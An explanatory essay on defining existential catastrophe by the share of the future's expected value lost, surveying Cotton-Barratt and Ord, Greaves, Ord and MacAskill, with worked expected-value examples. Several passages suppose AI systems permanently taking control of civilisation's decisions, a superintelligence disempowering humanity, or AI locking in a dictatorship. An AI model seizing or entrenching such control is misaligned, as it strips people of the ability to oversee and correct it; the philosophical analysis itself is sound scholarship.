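# Existential catastrophe defined by the fraction of future value lost

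## Why define an existential catastrophe by value and not by extinction?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends or ruins humanity's long-term future. Philosophers and researchers who study dangers such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced artificial intelligence disagree about how to define the term. Some definitions include only human extinction, the clearest example. Others also include futures in which people survive but lose most of what made the future worth protecting. One family of definitions measures the catastrophe by the share of the future's value that it destroys.

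An AI-managed future is a hard case for all of them. Suppose AI systems come to run the world's economy and governments, and run them well. Nobody dies in the transition, and people are safe, healthy and rich. The systems also decide the course of civilisation, including whether it settles other planets and what it builds there, and humans can never regain control of those decisions.

### Extinction as the dividing line

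The simplest definition counts only extinction as an existential catastrophe. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, begins with this version, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that ends the existence of our descendants. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like that it is easy to understand and marks a natural boundary, and they advise people to say "extinction risk" wherever that is all they mean. Under this definition, the AI-managed future is not an existential catastrophe, because everyone survives.

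"Existential Risk and Existential Hope: Definitions" argues that defining existential catastrophe as extinction is too narrow. In its Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth and uses mass surveillance to make rebellion impossible. It rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up enough ash to prevent agriculture for decades and the last humans die. On the extinction definition, the catastrophe is the eruption. Yet the worst of the damage came millennia earlier, when the regime made escape impossible. After that, it was only a matter of time before something killed off humanity. The timing matters in practice because anyone who wanted to save the long-term future would have had to act before the takeover, whereas preparing for volcanoes would have prolonged the regime.

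In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) adds cases in which extinction need not come early. A nuclear war or a pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction any closer. In such cases, far fewer people live, or their lives are much worse, and the loss of total future welfare is similar in scale to the loss from extinction.

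The extinction-based definition is also too broad. Greaves observes that humanity will inevitably die out, if only because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy. A species that lasted as long as physics allows would not have suffered a catastrophe in any sense that could guide a decision, so the extinction has to be premature. The biological species also doesn't matter in itself. *Homo sapiens* might evolve into a different species, or be replaced by genetically enhanced people or AI systems. If the successors had the intelligence and capacity for experience that make humans special, the change need not be a loss from an impartial point of view. Greaves even allows for successors that feel nothing themselves, provided that they create large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's phrase "our descendants" could already include some of these successors.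 Greaves therefore narrows the definition to "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life".

Each of these repairs relies on a judgement about value. Calling an extinction premature implies that something worth having would otherwise have followed, and calling a successor worthy implies that its existence is about as good as ours. Someone who makes these judgements is already asking how much value an event destroys, and it is hard to see why only extinction could destroy it.

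### Humanity's potential

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has always included more than extinction in the concept. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to his 2002 paper. His best-known definition, from the 2013 article *Existential Risk Reduction as Global Priority*, covers risks that intelligent life from Earth will die out too early, and risks of the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential" to develop in desirable ways. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks more briefly as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This includes extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord also counts an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia.

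Both definitions give the right answer in Example A. The catastrophe happens when the regime arises, since that is when the potential goes.

Bostrom's and Ord's definitions both depend on the word "potential". Bostrom does not make its meaning explicit, according to Convergence Analysis, and Ord says he has chosen not to define exactly how the set of possible futures determines it. Later work still uses the word. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), for example, refers to an unrecoverable decline in humanity's "potential to thrive".

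Whether the AI-managed future is an existential catastrophe depends on what "potential" means, which has not been defined. If humanity's potential is whatever humans can still choose to make of their future, they have lost nearly all of it to the AI systems, but if it is how well things are likely to turn out, much of it may remain. The comfort of the people living in that future doesn't settle the question. Ord argues that an event which merely froze civilisation in its present state would be an existential catastrophe if our potential greatly exceeds that state. He compares it to parents deciding not to educate their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may have a dreadful long-term outcome for the child. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays on improving the futures in which humanity survives, starts from the similar idea that a civilisation could avoid every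 near-term catastrophe and still fall far short of what was possible.

On one natural reading of Ord's *The Precipice*, our potential is the whole set of futures still open to us. Maheshwari objects in her review of the book, *If Now Isn't the Most Influential Time Ever, When Is?*, that this set includes genocides and ages of mass suffering, so extinction would be bad partly because it deprives us of those. She thinks the problem is easy to fix, either by counting only good futures or by locating the loss in the positive part of our potential. Both fixes need a way of telling good futures from bad ones, which is again a scale of value. Ord relies on one himself when he writes that losing our potential means getting locked into "a bad set of futures".

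*Sequence summary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that under the broader concept, a civilisation could last until the end of the universe and still count as the victim of an existential catastrophe, merely because it had much less welfare than we can imagine it having. That does seem an odd use of the word "existential". Greaves has some sympathy with the objection but thinks it is only about the label. If the word is wrong, the broader concept needs a better name, but it still needs a definition.

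### Expected value and the total view

The usual way to evaluate a set of possible futures is by its expected value, which is the average of their values weighted by their probabilities. For example, if a flourishing future worth 100 has an 80% chance and early extinction, worth 0, has a 20% chance, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80. If a new weapon then cut the chance of flourishing to 40%, the expected value would fall to 40, even though nobody had died yet and both futures were still possible.

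Where the 100 comes from is a question for ethics. The theory that most readily makes early extinction an enormous loss is the total view, which Greaves, in *Population axiology*, calls totalism. On this view one state of affairs is better than another exactly when it contains more well-being in total, so that

value = (number of people who ever live) × (their average lifetime well-being),

with zero well-being set at the level where a life becomes worth living. The count covers everyone who ever exists, past and future, and a good life a million years from now adds as much as a good life today.

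Maheshwari retells Derek Parfit's comparison of two nuclear wars. One war kills 99% of the world's population and leaves the survivors in a dark age that could last centuries. The other kills everyone. The second war causes only about 1% more deaths, but the survivors of the first can have descendants. Ord notes that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, enough for millions of future generations. Even one million generations of ten billion people each would total 10,000 trillion lives, more than a million times the number of people alive now. If most of those lives would be good, their absence is, on the total view, a far greater loss than all the deaths in either war. *Population Ethics*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, concludes that on the total view and many other moral views, reducing existential risk is one of the main moral issues facing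 humanity.

The total view implies that for any world, however good, there is a better one with a vast population whose lives are all barely worth living. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers find it unacceptable, and some alternatives to the total view make extinction seem much less bad. The average view ranks outcomes by average well-being alone, so if future people would be exactly as well off as the average person so far, early extinction would not make the outcome worse. A more radical alternative is that adding people to the world, without affecting anyone else, makes it neither better nor worse, so the million missing generations would be no loss in themselves. Jan Narveson summarized this idea by saying that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people".

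These rivals also have serious problems. The average view implies that it can be better to add a few people whose lives are not worth living than to add many whose lives are good but below average. Greaves reports a series of impossibility theorems showing that no theory of this kind can satisfy every condition that seems compelling at first. The choice between theories therefore remains open, and the claim that early extinction would be bad rests on a contested argument. Views that give preventing suffering far more weight than happiness may not support that claim, and people who think humans harm other species so much that the world would be better off without us do not accept it.

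Disagreement about values can be a reason to define existential catastrophe by value, even though people will then apply the definition differently. A person who doubts that extinction would be very bad has no use for a concept that covers only extinction, but would probably still want a word for a permanent worldwide tyranny, as Greaves points out. She assumes for simplicity that premature extinction would be enormously bad, and counts any event about as bad as that or worse as an existential catastrophe, whether or not anyone dies. Someone who rejects the assumption would need a different benchmark.

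### Why potential comes in degrees

In Cotton-Barratt and Ord's Example B, as in Example A, a totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, but now there is a slight chance that humanity will one day escape. It is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition, which requires the destruction of potential to be permanent. Denying that the takeover is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because we have the same reasons to prevent it as to prevent the one in Example A. But calling it one becomes very odd if humanity escapes and recovers, since the loss was then not permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the problem arises because "potential isn't binary", and the takeover curtails it without eliminating it.

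Ord's later book partly allows for this by counting cases in which the destruction is nearly complete, including those with a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague, requiring only that the greater part of our potential be gone. Convergence Analysis would put "the vast majority" in the definition itself. However, both phrases make sense only if potential is some kind of quantity, and we still have to say which.

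Greaves tests possible definitions of humanity's "potential" on a version of Example B in which the chance of overthrowing the regime is around 1%. If potential means the value of the best future that remains possible, the takeover doesn't reduce it, because the best future is still possible under the regime. Taken literally, this definition implies that even extinction wouldn't reduce potential, since a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. A second definition is how well things would go if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. This excludes many of the cases people worry about, which are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to follow that course. The remaining option is to weight the value of each future by its probability, which makes potential the same as expected value.

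In the earlier example, the expected value before the regime's takeover was 80. Suppose that life under permanent tyranny is worth 0 and that an escape would fully restore the old prospects. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value after the takeover is 0.01 × 80 = 0.8, a loss of 99%. With a 50% chance the loss is half, and with a 90% chance it is a tenth. The loss changes gradually with the chance of escape, so there is no point at which potential switches from present to absent. Whether humanity later escapes doesn't affect how much expected value was lost at the time of the takeover, which removes the oddity in Example B. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of "a large fraction of expected value".

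## How does a definition by loss of expected value work?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord leave most of the terms in their definition open. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world, so a utilitarian and a religious believer can both use the definition while disagreeing about which events meet it. The size of the fraction is open too. In the published report they wrote "a large fraction", which could mean 40% or 90%. When they announced the report on an online forum, commenters quoted the definition, perhaps from an earlier draft, as the loss of "most expected value", which would mean more than half.

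A definition based on expected value doesn't require anyone to want a galactic civilisation. Someone who thinks the best future is a stable population living well on Earth can apply it just as easily, and will get a different list of catastrophes. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field, calls Bostrom's original definitions "techno-utopian" and treats the ones based on expected value as more abstract versions of the same thing. That criticism may still be fair to the way many people interpret "value".

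Unusually, this definition allows humanity to suffer several existential catastrophes in a row. Suppose that after the totalitarian takeover with a slight chance of escape, the regime perfects its surveillance and the chance disappears. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count this as another existential catastrophe. If the takeover cut expected value from 80 to 0.8, it destroyed 99% of it, and losing the chance of escape destroys the remaining 0.8. Under a definition that treats potential as either present or absent, only one of these events can be an existential catastrophe.

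However, the takeover reduced expected value by 79.2, while the end of hope reduced it by 0.8, about a hundredth as much. Because the definition compares each loss with the expected value that remained just before it, we can learn little from the label "existential catastrophe" about which event it would be more important to prevent.

### Value after the fact

Before settling on expected value, Greaves considers a definition without the word "expected", on which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. This definition depends on how things actually turn out (the *ex post* value), while one using expected value depends on the prospects at the time (the *ex ante* value).

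On the after-the-fact definition, nobody can be sure at the time that an existential catastrophe has happened. If a dictatorship has a 1% chance of falling, there is a 1% chance that its takeover was not an existential catastrophe. Greaves does not think this makes the definition useless. Existential *risk* would still be a matter of probabilities, and anyone who made such a takeover less likely would be reducing that risk.

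Greaves is more troubled by cases that the definition includes. Suppose somebody helps another person cross the road. Even an act this small can change which people are born later, and in this case the effects lead, a century later, to a permanent totalitarian takeover. Because the act caused the loss of most of the future's value, the definition counts it as an existential catastrophe. This label is odd, but she notes that the oddity may be harmless. Nobody could have foreseen the result, and refusing to help was just as likely to end in disaster, so the label gives no one a reason to stop helping people across roads.

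One possible repair is to count only the harm that belongs to the event itself. The 2004 Boxing Day tsunami, for example, was a catastrophe partly because we count the deaths as part of "the tsunami". But this rule would exclude the standard examples of existential catastrophe, since most of the loss from extinction or a permanent dictatorship comes long afterward. Another repair is to count only losses that follow from the event in a reasonably predictable way. Greaves observes that this is already close to a definition based on prospects, and it is simpler to use expected value directly.

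The two approaches also differ over near misses. In the forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a commenter offered the eruption of the Toba supervolcano as a past existential catastrophe, claiming that it left only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans. That claim is disputed, but if it is true, extinction may have been very likely at the time, which would have sharply reduced the expected value of the future. The eruption can therefore count as an existential catastrophe under an expected-value definition, even though humanity recovered and most of the future's value survived.

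### The zero point and the loss threshold

Measuring the fraction of value lost requires a zero point, which Greaves sets at extinction. She takes the value of humanity's future to be the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This includes the value of humanity's effects on animals and other beings, but not value that has nothing to do with us, such as the pleasures of aliens we never meet.

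The fraction of value lost can depend heavily on where we set zero. Suppose we score whole histories of the world, and everything that has already happened adds 1,000 to every score. A takeover that cuts the value of the future from 80 to 0.8 then cuts the total from 1,080 to 1,000.8, a loss of about 7%. If we instead measure from extinction, which scores 1,000 on this scale, the loss is 79.2 out of 80, or 99%. Subtracting the score for extinction removes the past's contribution.

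Greaves writes the test as an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X])

where:

- V is the value of each possible way the world could go;
- p is the set of probabilities we start with, and E[V, p] is the expected value they give;
- p_C is what those probabilities become when we suppose that C happens;
- X is immediate, painless human extinction, and p_X is what the probabilities become when we suppose that;
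- α is the loss threshold, a large fraction below 1.

The left-hand side is the expected value that C would destroy, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction would destroy. So an event qualifies if it is more than α times as bad as extinction. Extinction always qualifies if it would be a loss at all, because it destroys 100% of the value in the bracket. An event can also destroy more than 100% of that value. If a regime took over and tortured most of its subjects, so that expected value fell from 80 to −40, the loss would be 120 out of 80, or 150%.

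The inequality gives the wrong result for people who think humanity's future is worse than nothing. For them the bracket is negative, so the right-hand side is too. An event that made no difference would have a loss of zero, which is greater than a negative number, so it would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves's assumption that premature extinction would be enormously bad rules this out.

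Greaves says that α might be 90%, but that 50% would also be reasonable. She thinks this vagueness is good because the ordinary concept is vague in the same way. The choice of α matters most for catastrophes that leave a real chance of recovery. In the dictatorship example, the loss equals the chance that the regime lasts. The takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe only if the chance of escape is below 10% when α is 90%, or below 50% when α is 50%.

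Losses under the threshold can still be very large. Convergence Analysis suggests the name "non-existential trajectory changes" for lasting losses that fall short of the vast majority of humanity's potential, and warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay on priorities for the long-term future, proposes a broader category of "grand challenges", events for which the surrounding decisions change expected value by at least 0.1%. By that standard, a 5% loss would be a major concern, although it is far too small to meet any threshold α that Greaves suggests.

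### Whose probabilities?

Expected value depends on probabilities, and people disagree about those. If the definition used whatever probabilities a person happened to believe, their irrational pessimism could count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves mentions a bad day, or a tingle in the little finger, that makes someone irrationally gloomy about humanity's future. Their estimate of its value might collapse even though nothing about the future has changed.

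She therefore prefers evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given a body of evidence, whether or not anyone has worked it out correctly. These still vary with the evidence, so two people who know different things, or one person at different times, can be right to give different answers about whether an event would be an existential catastrophe.

Greaves gives several reasons why we cannot identify existential catastrophes just by watching for a sharp fall in expected value as evidence comes in. After human extinction, nobody is left whose evidence could change, so this method would miss the clearest existential catastrophe. Her case of *Secret lock-in* shows two more problems. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for nearly everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes.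 But powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, and only its inner core knows. The public's evidence might never reveal the lock-in, so expected value might never fall sharply. If people did find out years later, the fall would come long after the regime had become permanent.

We need a way to suppose that an event happens, whether or not anyone would notice it, and work out how the probabilities change. Greaves considers two ways to do this, conditioning and counterfactual imaging.

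### Conditioning and imaging

Conditioning is the usual way of updating on new information. We discard every possible world in which the event doesn't happen and scale up the probabilities of the others, keeping their proportions the same. Imaging instead moves each discarded world's probability to the most similar worlds in which the event happens. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals*, illustrates the difference with people who avoid going to the doctor to reduce the probability that they are seriously ill. Going to the doctor is evidence of illness, so conditioning on a visit raises the probability that a person is ill. But the visit doesn't cause the illness, so imaging doesn't change that probability.

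Discovering a secret lock-in is like going to the doctor. Suppose that, given the public's evidence, the dictatorship has a 20% chance of being permanent. If a permanent dictatorship is worth 0 and a future in which the regime falls is worth 100, the expected value is 80. Suppose also that compelling evidence of permanence would probably come to light if the regime were permanent, and that there is a 1% chance that such evidence would appear even if it were not. The table shows what each operation does when we suppose that this evidence appears.

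| Possible world | Starting probability | After conditioning | After imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, evidence appears | 19% | 95% | 20% |
| Permanent, no evidence | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Not permanent, misleading evidence appears | 1% | 5% | 80% |
| Not permanent, no evidence | 79% | 0% | 0% |
| **Expected value** | **80** | **5** | **80** |

With conditioning, expected value falls from 80 to 5, a loss of about 94%, so the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe even if α is 90%. With imaging, expected value doesn't fall, because the 79% probability assigned to worlds with no lock-in and no evidence moves to worlds with no lock-in but misleading evidence.

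Imaging counts only the difference the discovery would make, and discovering evidence of a lock-in doesn't make the dictatorship permanent. This is why the chance that the evidence is misleading can be as high as 80%. One might object that if people discovered evidence of a lock-in, there probably would be one. Greaves replies that this reasons backwards from an effect to its cause. If the news made the resistance give up, imaging would count that effect.

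If astronomers discovered that a comet was about to hit the Earth, it seems right to call the impact the catastrophe, not the discovery. A commenter on the forum where Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report worried that an expected-value definition would get such cases wrong, and would even encourage people to keep expected value high by not looking into existential risks.

The worry about research is probably overstated. In the table, there is a 20% chance that evidence appears, which would lower expected value to 5, and an 80% chance that it doesn't, which would raise it to 98.75. The average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 98.75 = 80, the same as the starting value. Greaves makes the same point without numbers, arguing that we plausibly could not make the bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. Counting the discovery as a catastrophe would therefore not lead anyone to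 spend money badly. Her preference for imaging rests on an intuition about what should be called a catastrophe, which she says others could reasonably reject. They would be taking a side in an older dispute in decision theory over whether to judge an act by the outcomes it is evidence for or only by those it causes.

### Objective chances and old catastrophes

Cotton-Barratt and Ord avoid the problem differently, by using objective probabilities. If AI has already made the dictatorship permanent, the objective chance of recovery is close to zero whatever people believe, so a later discovery can't lower it much further. When a forum commenter asked them where such probabilities come from, the reply was that they are roughly an average over the judgements of many hypothetical observers, and that people who disliked the word "objective" could imagine an outside observer who was well but not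 perfectly informed. The commenter was not persuaded that an average of subjective guesses would be objective.

Greaves develops a version of the definition using objective chances. An existential catastrophe occurs between two dates if expected value falls by more than α times the loss that extinction would have caused at the first date. There is no need to suppose that the event happens, because the chances change when it does.

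These cannot be the chances of fundamental physics. If physics is deterministic, the actual future has had a probability of 1 all along, so nothing that happens can change the future's expected value. But we talk sensibly about chances at a higher level. A fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even in a deterministic world, and President Kennedy could put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Biology, psychology and social science may give different chances for the same event, though, and it isn't clear why any one of them should decide whether the event was an existential catastrophe. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because this problem makes the chance version unhelpfully complicated, but she does not think the question is settled.

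Comparing two dates can capture a gradual decline. Seven successive events that each destroy 10% of the remaining expected value together destroy 52% of the initial expected value, and 22 of them destroy just over 90%. No single event comes close to either of Greaves's thresholds, but comparing the first date with the last shows the whole loss. Convergence Analysis argues that "existential catastrophe" should cover such slow declines, including those without any event that people would ordinarily call a catastrophe. A handover of power to AI systems over several decades could be one. With evidential probabilities, we would have to treat the whole series as one event.

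A definition that uses evidential probabilities can also fail to count catastrophes that have already happened. Suppose a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010 and everyone has known about it since. In 2023, Greaves asks whether the takeover was an existential catastrophe. The evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value of the future. The loss is therefore zero, and the definition doesn't count the takeover as an existential catastrophe.

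A fairly natural solution to this "problem of old catastrophes" is to use the probabilities from just before the event. Relative to the evidence in 2009, the takeover would have been an existential catastrophe, and that may be all we mean when we say in 2023 that it was one. Greaves also points out that philosophers of science have long discussed a similar "problem of old evidence", in which a fact that scientists already know cannot raise the probability of a new theory, although it often seems to support it. For example, astronomers knew about the irregularities in Mercury's orbit long before Einstein's general relativity explained them. She argues that there must be some adequate answer to that problem, and that a similar answer should work here. Readers who are less confident can use objective chances, for which the problem does not arise.

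### What remains of "potential" and "permanent"

Greaves tests three readings of "potential" on the dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship involves no loss of potential. She considers counting only "live" possibilities, to exclude far-fetched ones. But a possibility is live when it is probable enough, so this restriction already brings in probabilities.

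Humanity's potential can be defined as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. The loss then depends on what humanity could still achieve by acting that well. Suppose an uprising against the takeover would have a 90% chance of success if everybody played their part, and success would fully restore humanity's earlier prospects. The takeover then destroys only 10% of humanity's potential, which is too little to count as an existential catastrophe at either of Greaves's thresholds.

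The takeover is an existential catastrophe only on the expected-value reading, which puts the loss at 99%. Greaves thinks it less confusing to leave the word "potential" out of the official definition, since on this reading it is just another name for expected value.

The word "permanent" is harder to drop, because the inequality doesn't require the loss to last. In Greaves's case of *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, a powerful sadist creates an enormous number of people in the twenty-first century and tortures them throughout their lives. These victims outnumber everyone we would expect to live after 2200, but they have no descendants. The sadist dies, and from 2200 life goes on as normal. If there are enough victims, the loss of expected value is as large as the loss from extinction, so this is an existential catastrophe under the inequality.

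That verdict is not absurd, since the case is at least as bad as the others. But people who work on existential risk don't worry about cases like it, only about events that would make the rest of humanity's future worse. Greaves therefore suggests adding a permanence condition, which makes the definition less general but focuses attention on those events.

The sadist's damage is permanent in one sense, because the value will always have been lost. To exclude this case, the condition has to apply to the value of the future *from each later date onwards*. From 2200 onwards, the future is as good as it would have been anyway, so the loss is not permanent in this second sense.

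Requiring permanence made Bostrom's definition awkward when there was a slight chance of escape. A definition by loss of expected value can require permanence without this problem if we judge permanence by the probabilities at the time of the event. Just after the takeover, the expected value of the future from any later date is far lower than it would have been, even allowing for the 1% chance of escape. The loss therefore counts as permanent even if an escape happens centuries later.

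Under Greaves's preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it brings about a lasting loss of much of humanity's expected value. "Humanity" here means Earth-originating intelligent sentient life. She measures the fraction lost with immediate, painless extinction as the zero point, uses evidential probabilities, and interprets "brings about" in terms of counterfactual imaging. She considers the after-the-fact version, which omits the word "expected", a reasonable alternative.

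### Existential eucatastrophes

An event might greatly increase the expected value of the future, just as another can destroy most of it. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call such an increase an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an example, since the planet's future may have become far more valuable once life existed. The rise of intelligence may have been another, if it was not inevitable.

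If humanity escapes the dictatorship against the odds, expected value rises from 0.8 back to 80. The takeover was still an existential catastrophe, but the escape is a eucatastrophe that makes up for it.

Greaves counts an event as a eucatastrophe only if it increases the expected value of humanity's future by an amount comparable to, or greater than, the existing expected value. This makes eucatastrophes impossible when expected value is already close to the value of the best possible future. If the best possible future is worth 100 and expected value is 80, an event could raise expected value by at most 25%. If expected value is only 10, an event that guaranteed the best future would multiply it by ten.

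The same issue can lead to either an existential catastrophe or a eucatastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI will turn out well, giving a future worth 100, and that otherwise the future will be worth 10. Expected value is 55. Success would raise it by 45, or 82%, and failure would lower it by the same amount. With α at 50%, failure would be an existential catastrophe, and success could reasonably count as a eucatastrophe. Making success more likely would therefore both reduce existential risk and increase existential hope. Greaves points out that this symmetry disappears if success is already almost certain. Failure would still be a catastrophe, but success would add very little expected value.

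An event also differs from something that never happens. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that Bostrom's definition compares us with the best we could achieve, so it counts failing to achieve a eucatastrophe as a catastrophe. But if life never arises on a planet where it might have, it is strange to call this a catastrophe lasting billions of years, and clearer to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe. Similarly, Greaves suggests that the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet might be a eucatastrophe, while humanity's never building one would not be an event at all. Something that made settlement much less likely could still be an existential catastrophe.

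### When a small chance carries most of the value

A more basic objection is to expected value itself. In the forum discussion of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, a commenter pointed out that a very unlikely but enormously valuable outcome can make up most of the future's expected value. An event that ruled out this outcome would destroy much of that value, but the commenter was not sure it would be a catastrophe.

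For example, suppose there is a 99% chance that the future will be worth 20 and a 1% chance that it will be worth 10,000. Expected value is 0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 10,000 = 119.8. If an event makes it certain that the future will be worth 20, expected value falls to 20, a loss of 83%. With α at 50%, this is an existential catastrophe, even though there was already a 99% chance that the future would be worth 20.

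A commenter in the thread replied that Bostrom has exactly this kind of case in mind. Humanity may have only a small chance of settling the galaxy, but that chance accounts for much of the expected value, so an event that prevented settlement would be a catastrophe. The commenter conceded that many of the usual examples, such as a comet strike, also do terrible damage in the short term. But people who use the concept normally want to include a future stuck without further progress, even if billions of people live good lives in it.

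This accepts the consequence that troubled the commenter, and gives anyone who doesn't already share Bostrom's view little reason to accept it. Someone who still finds it wrong can reject either the assumption about value or the way of making decisions under uncertainty. They can deny that any future could be worth 500 times as much as an ordinary good one, or they can give less weight to tiny chances of huge outcomes. Greaves allows for the second response, since she uses expected value only because it is the orthodox measure, and says that people with another decision theory can substitute their own. Without one of these changes, an AI-managed future in which billions of people live well could be an existential catastrophe because it ended a small chance of something vastly better.

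## A fraction of what: the expected future or the best one?

Greaves's definition measures an event against the value we currently expect the future to have. Newer work measures whole futures against the best that humanity could achieve. Both produce a fraction of value lost and are easy to confuse, but the fractions can be very different. If people already expect a mediocre future, an event that makes mediocrity certain destroys little expected value, even though most of the value that was possible is lost.

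Here, *loss* means the share of expected value that an event destroys, and *shortfall* means the share of the best feasible value that a future fails to reach. A future can have a large shortfall even if no event caused a loss, because nothing ever made it better.

### A scale built from gambles

To measure a shortfall, we need a number for how good each future is. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay in the *Better Futures* series, gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. Extinction here means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile when all the ways the future could go are ranked from worst to best, using well-informed probabilities. Physics allows better futures, which score above 1, but there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting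 one. Futures worse than extinction score below 0.

Gambles fix the values in between. Take a guaranteed future, and compare it with a gamble that gives a best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. If p is nearly 1, the gamble is better. If p is nearly 0, the guaranteed future is better. At some point in between they are equally good, and that value of p is the value of the future:

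value of a future = p, when having it for certain is exactly as good as a chance p of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − p of extinction.

A future worth 0.3 is exactly as good as a gamble with a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction would be better.

Economists use this method, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, to put numbers on a person's preferences. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply it to judgements about which prospects are better from an impartial point of view. It works for any moral view that meets four conditions:

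- **Completeness:** for any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** mixing the same third prospect into A and B, with the same probability, doesn't change which is better.

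Some reasonable views fail these conditions. For example, the view that a future of great art and a future of great happiness are not comparable violates completeness. But a view doesn't have to be consequentialist to fit the scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a person can hope for a gamble because its prospects are better and still think it would be wrong to take it on behalf of everyone else.

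Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future worth at least 0.9 a eutopia, or near-best future, and one worth at least 0.5 a mostly-great future. These thresholds matter much less than Greaves's loss threshold α, which determines whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill say there is "nothing magical" about the 50% line. Going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55, since both add ten percentage points to the chance of the best feasible future in the equivalent gamble.

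The top of the scale can move because it is set by a percentile, which depends on probabilities. Suppose that on some independent scale the best feasible future is worth 1,000 and we expect 100, or 10% of it. We then learn that less is achievable than we thought and revise the figures to 400 and 80. Expected value has fallen by a fifth, but the fraction of the best feasible value has doubled to 20%. In a supplement to *Better Futures*, MacAskill and Philip Trammell avoid this confusion by using their original estimate of the best feasible future to evaluate the future both before and after an action.

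### Surviving and Flourishing

The same supplement uses the scale to break the expected value of the future into two factors:

expected value ≈ S × F

S, for Surviving, is the probability that no event this century locks in a future with roughly zero value. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we do survive. The full formula has a second term for futures in which we don't survive, but it is close to zero by definition. MacAskill and Trammell also set aside the risk of ruin in later centuries, treating it as a constant that our actions don't affect. F assumes that humanity gets through those centuries too.

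"Surviving" here means avoiding a future worth roughly nothing, defined as one with a value between −0.001 and 0.001. Extinction falls in this range, but so do some futures in which people stay alive. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, gives the example of a valueless superintelligence that disempowers humanity without causing its extinction. An AI takeover that led to a future worth 0.02 would instead count as survival with a low value for F. MacAskill and Trammell admit that this can be unintuitive. They considered sorting futures by whether humans control them, but found that line very blurry, and they don't think that losing human control would make the future worth about nothing.

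MacAskill puts the chance of surviving this century above 80%, and the value of the future given survival below 10% of the best feasible future's. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, expected value would be 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Eliminating every risk to survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Even raising the value given survival from 10% to 12.5% would add as much expected value as eliminating all the risk.

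The ratio depends heavily on S and F. It falls to 1.9 with S at 65% and F at 50%, values MacAskill and Trammell consider reasonable, and rises to 9,801 with S at 99% and F at 1%. MacAskill says that the argument doesn't hold for people who think catastrophe is very likely. If F is 10%, the two gains are equal when the chance of survival is also 10%. The comparison also leaves out how hard either problem would be to solve, which he regards as the weakest point in the case for working on Flourishing.

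His figure for survival is fairly ordinary. He cites extinction forecasts of about 4% from the prediction platform Metaculus and 1% from a survey of forecasters with strong track records, as well as Ord's estimate of 16% for all existential risk this century. His 10% figure for the value of a surviving future is far more contestable, and it has the larger effect on the results below.

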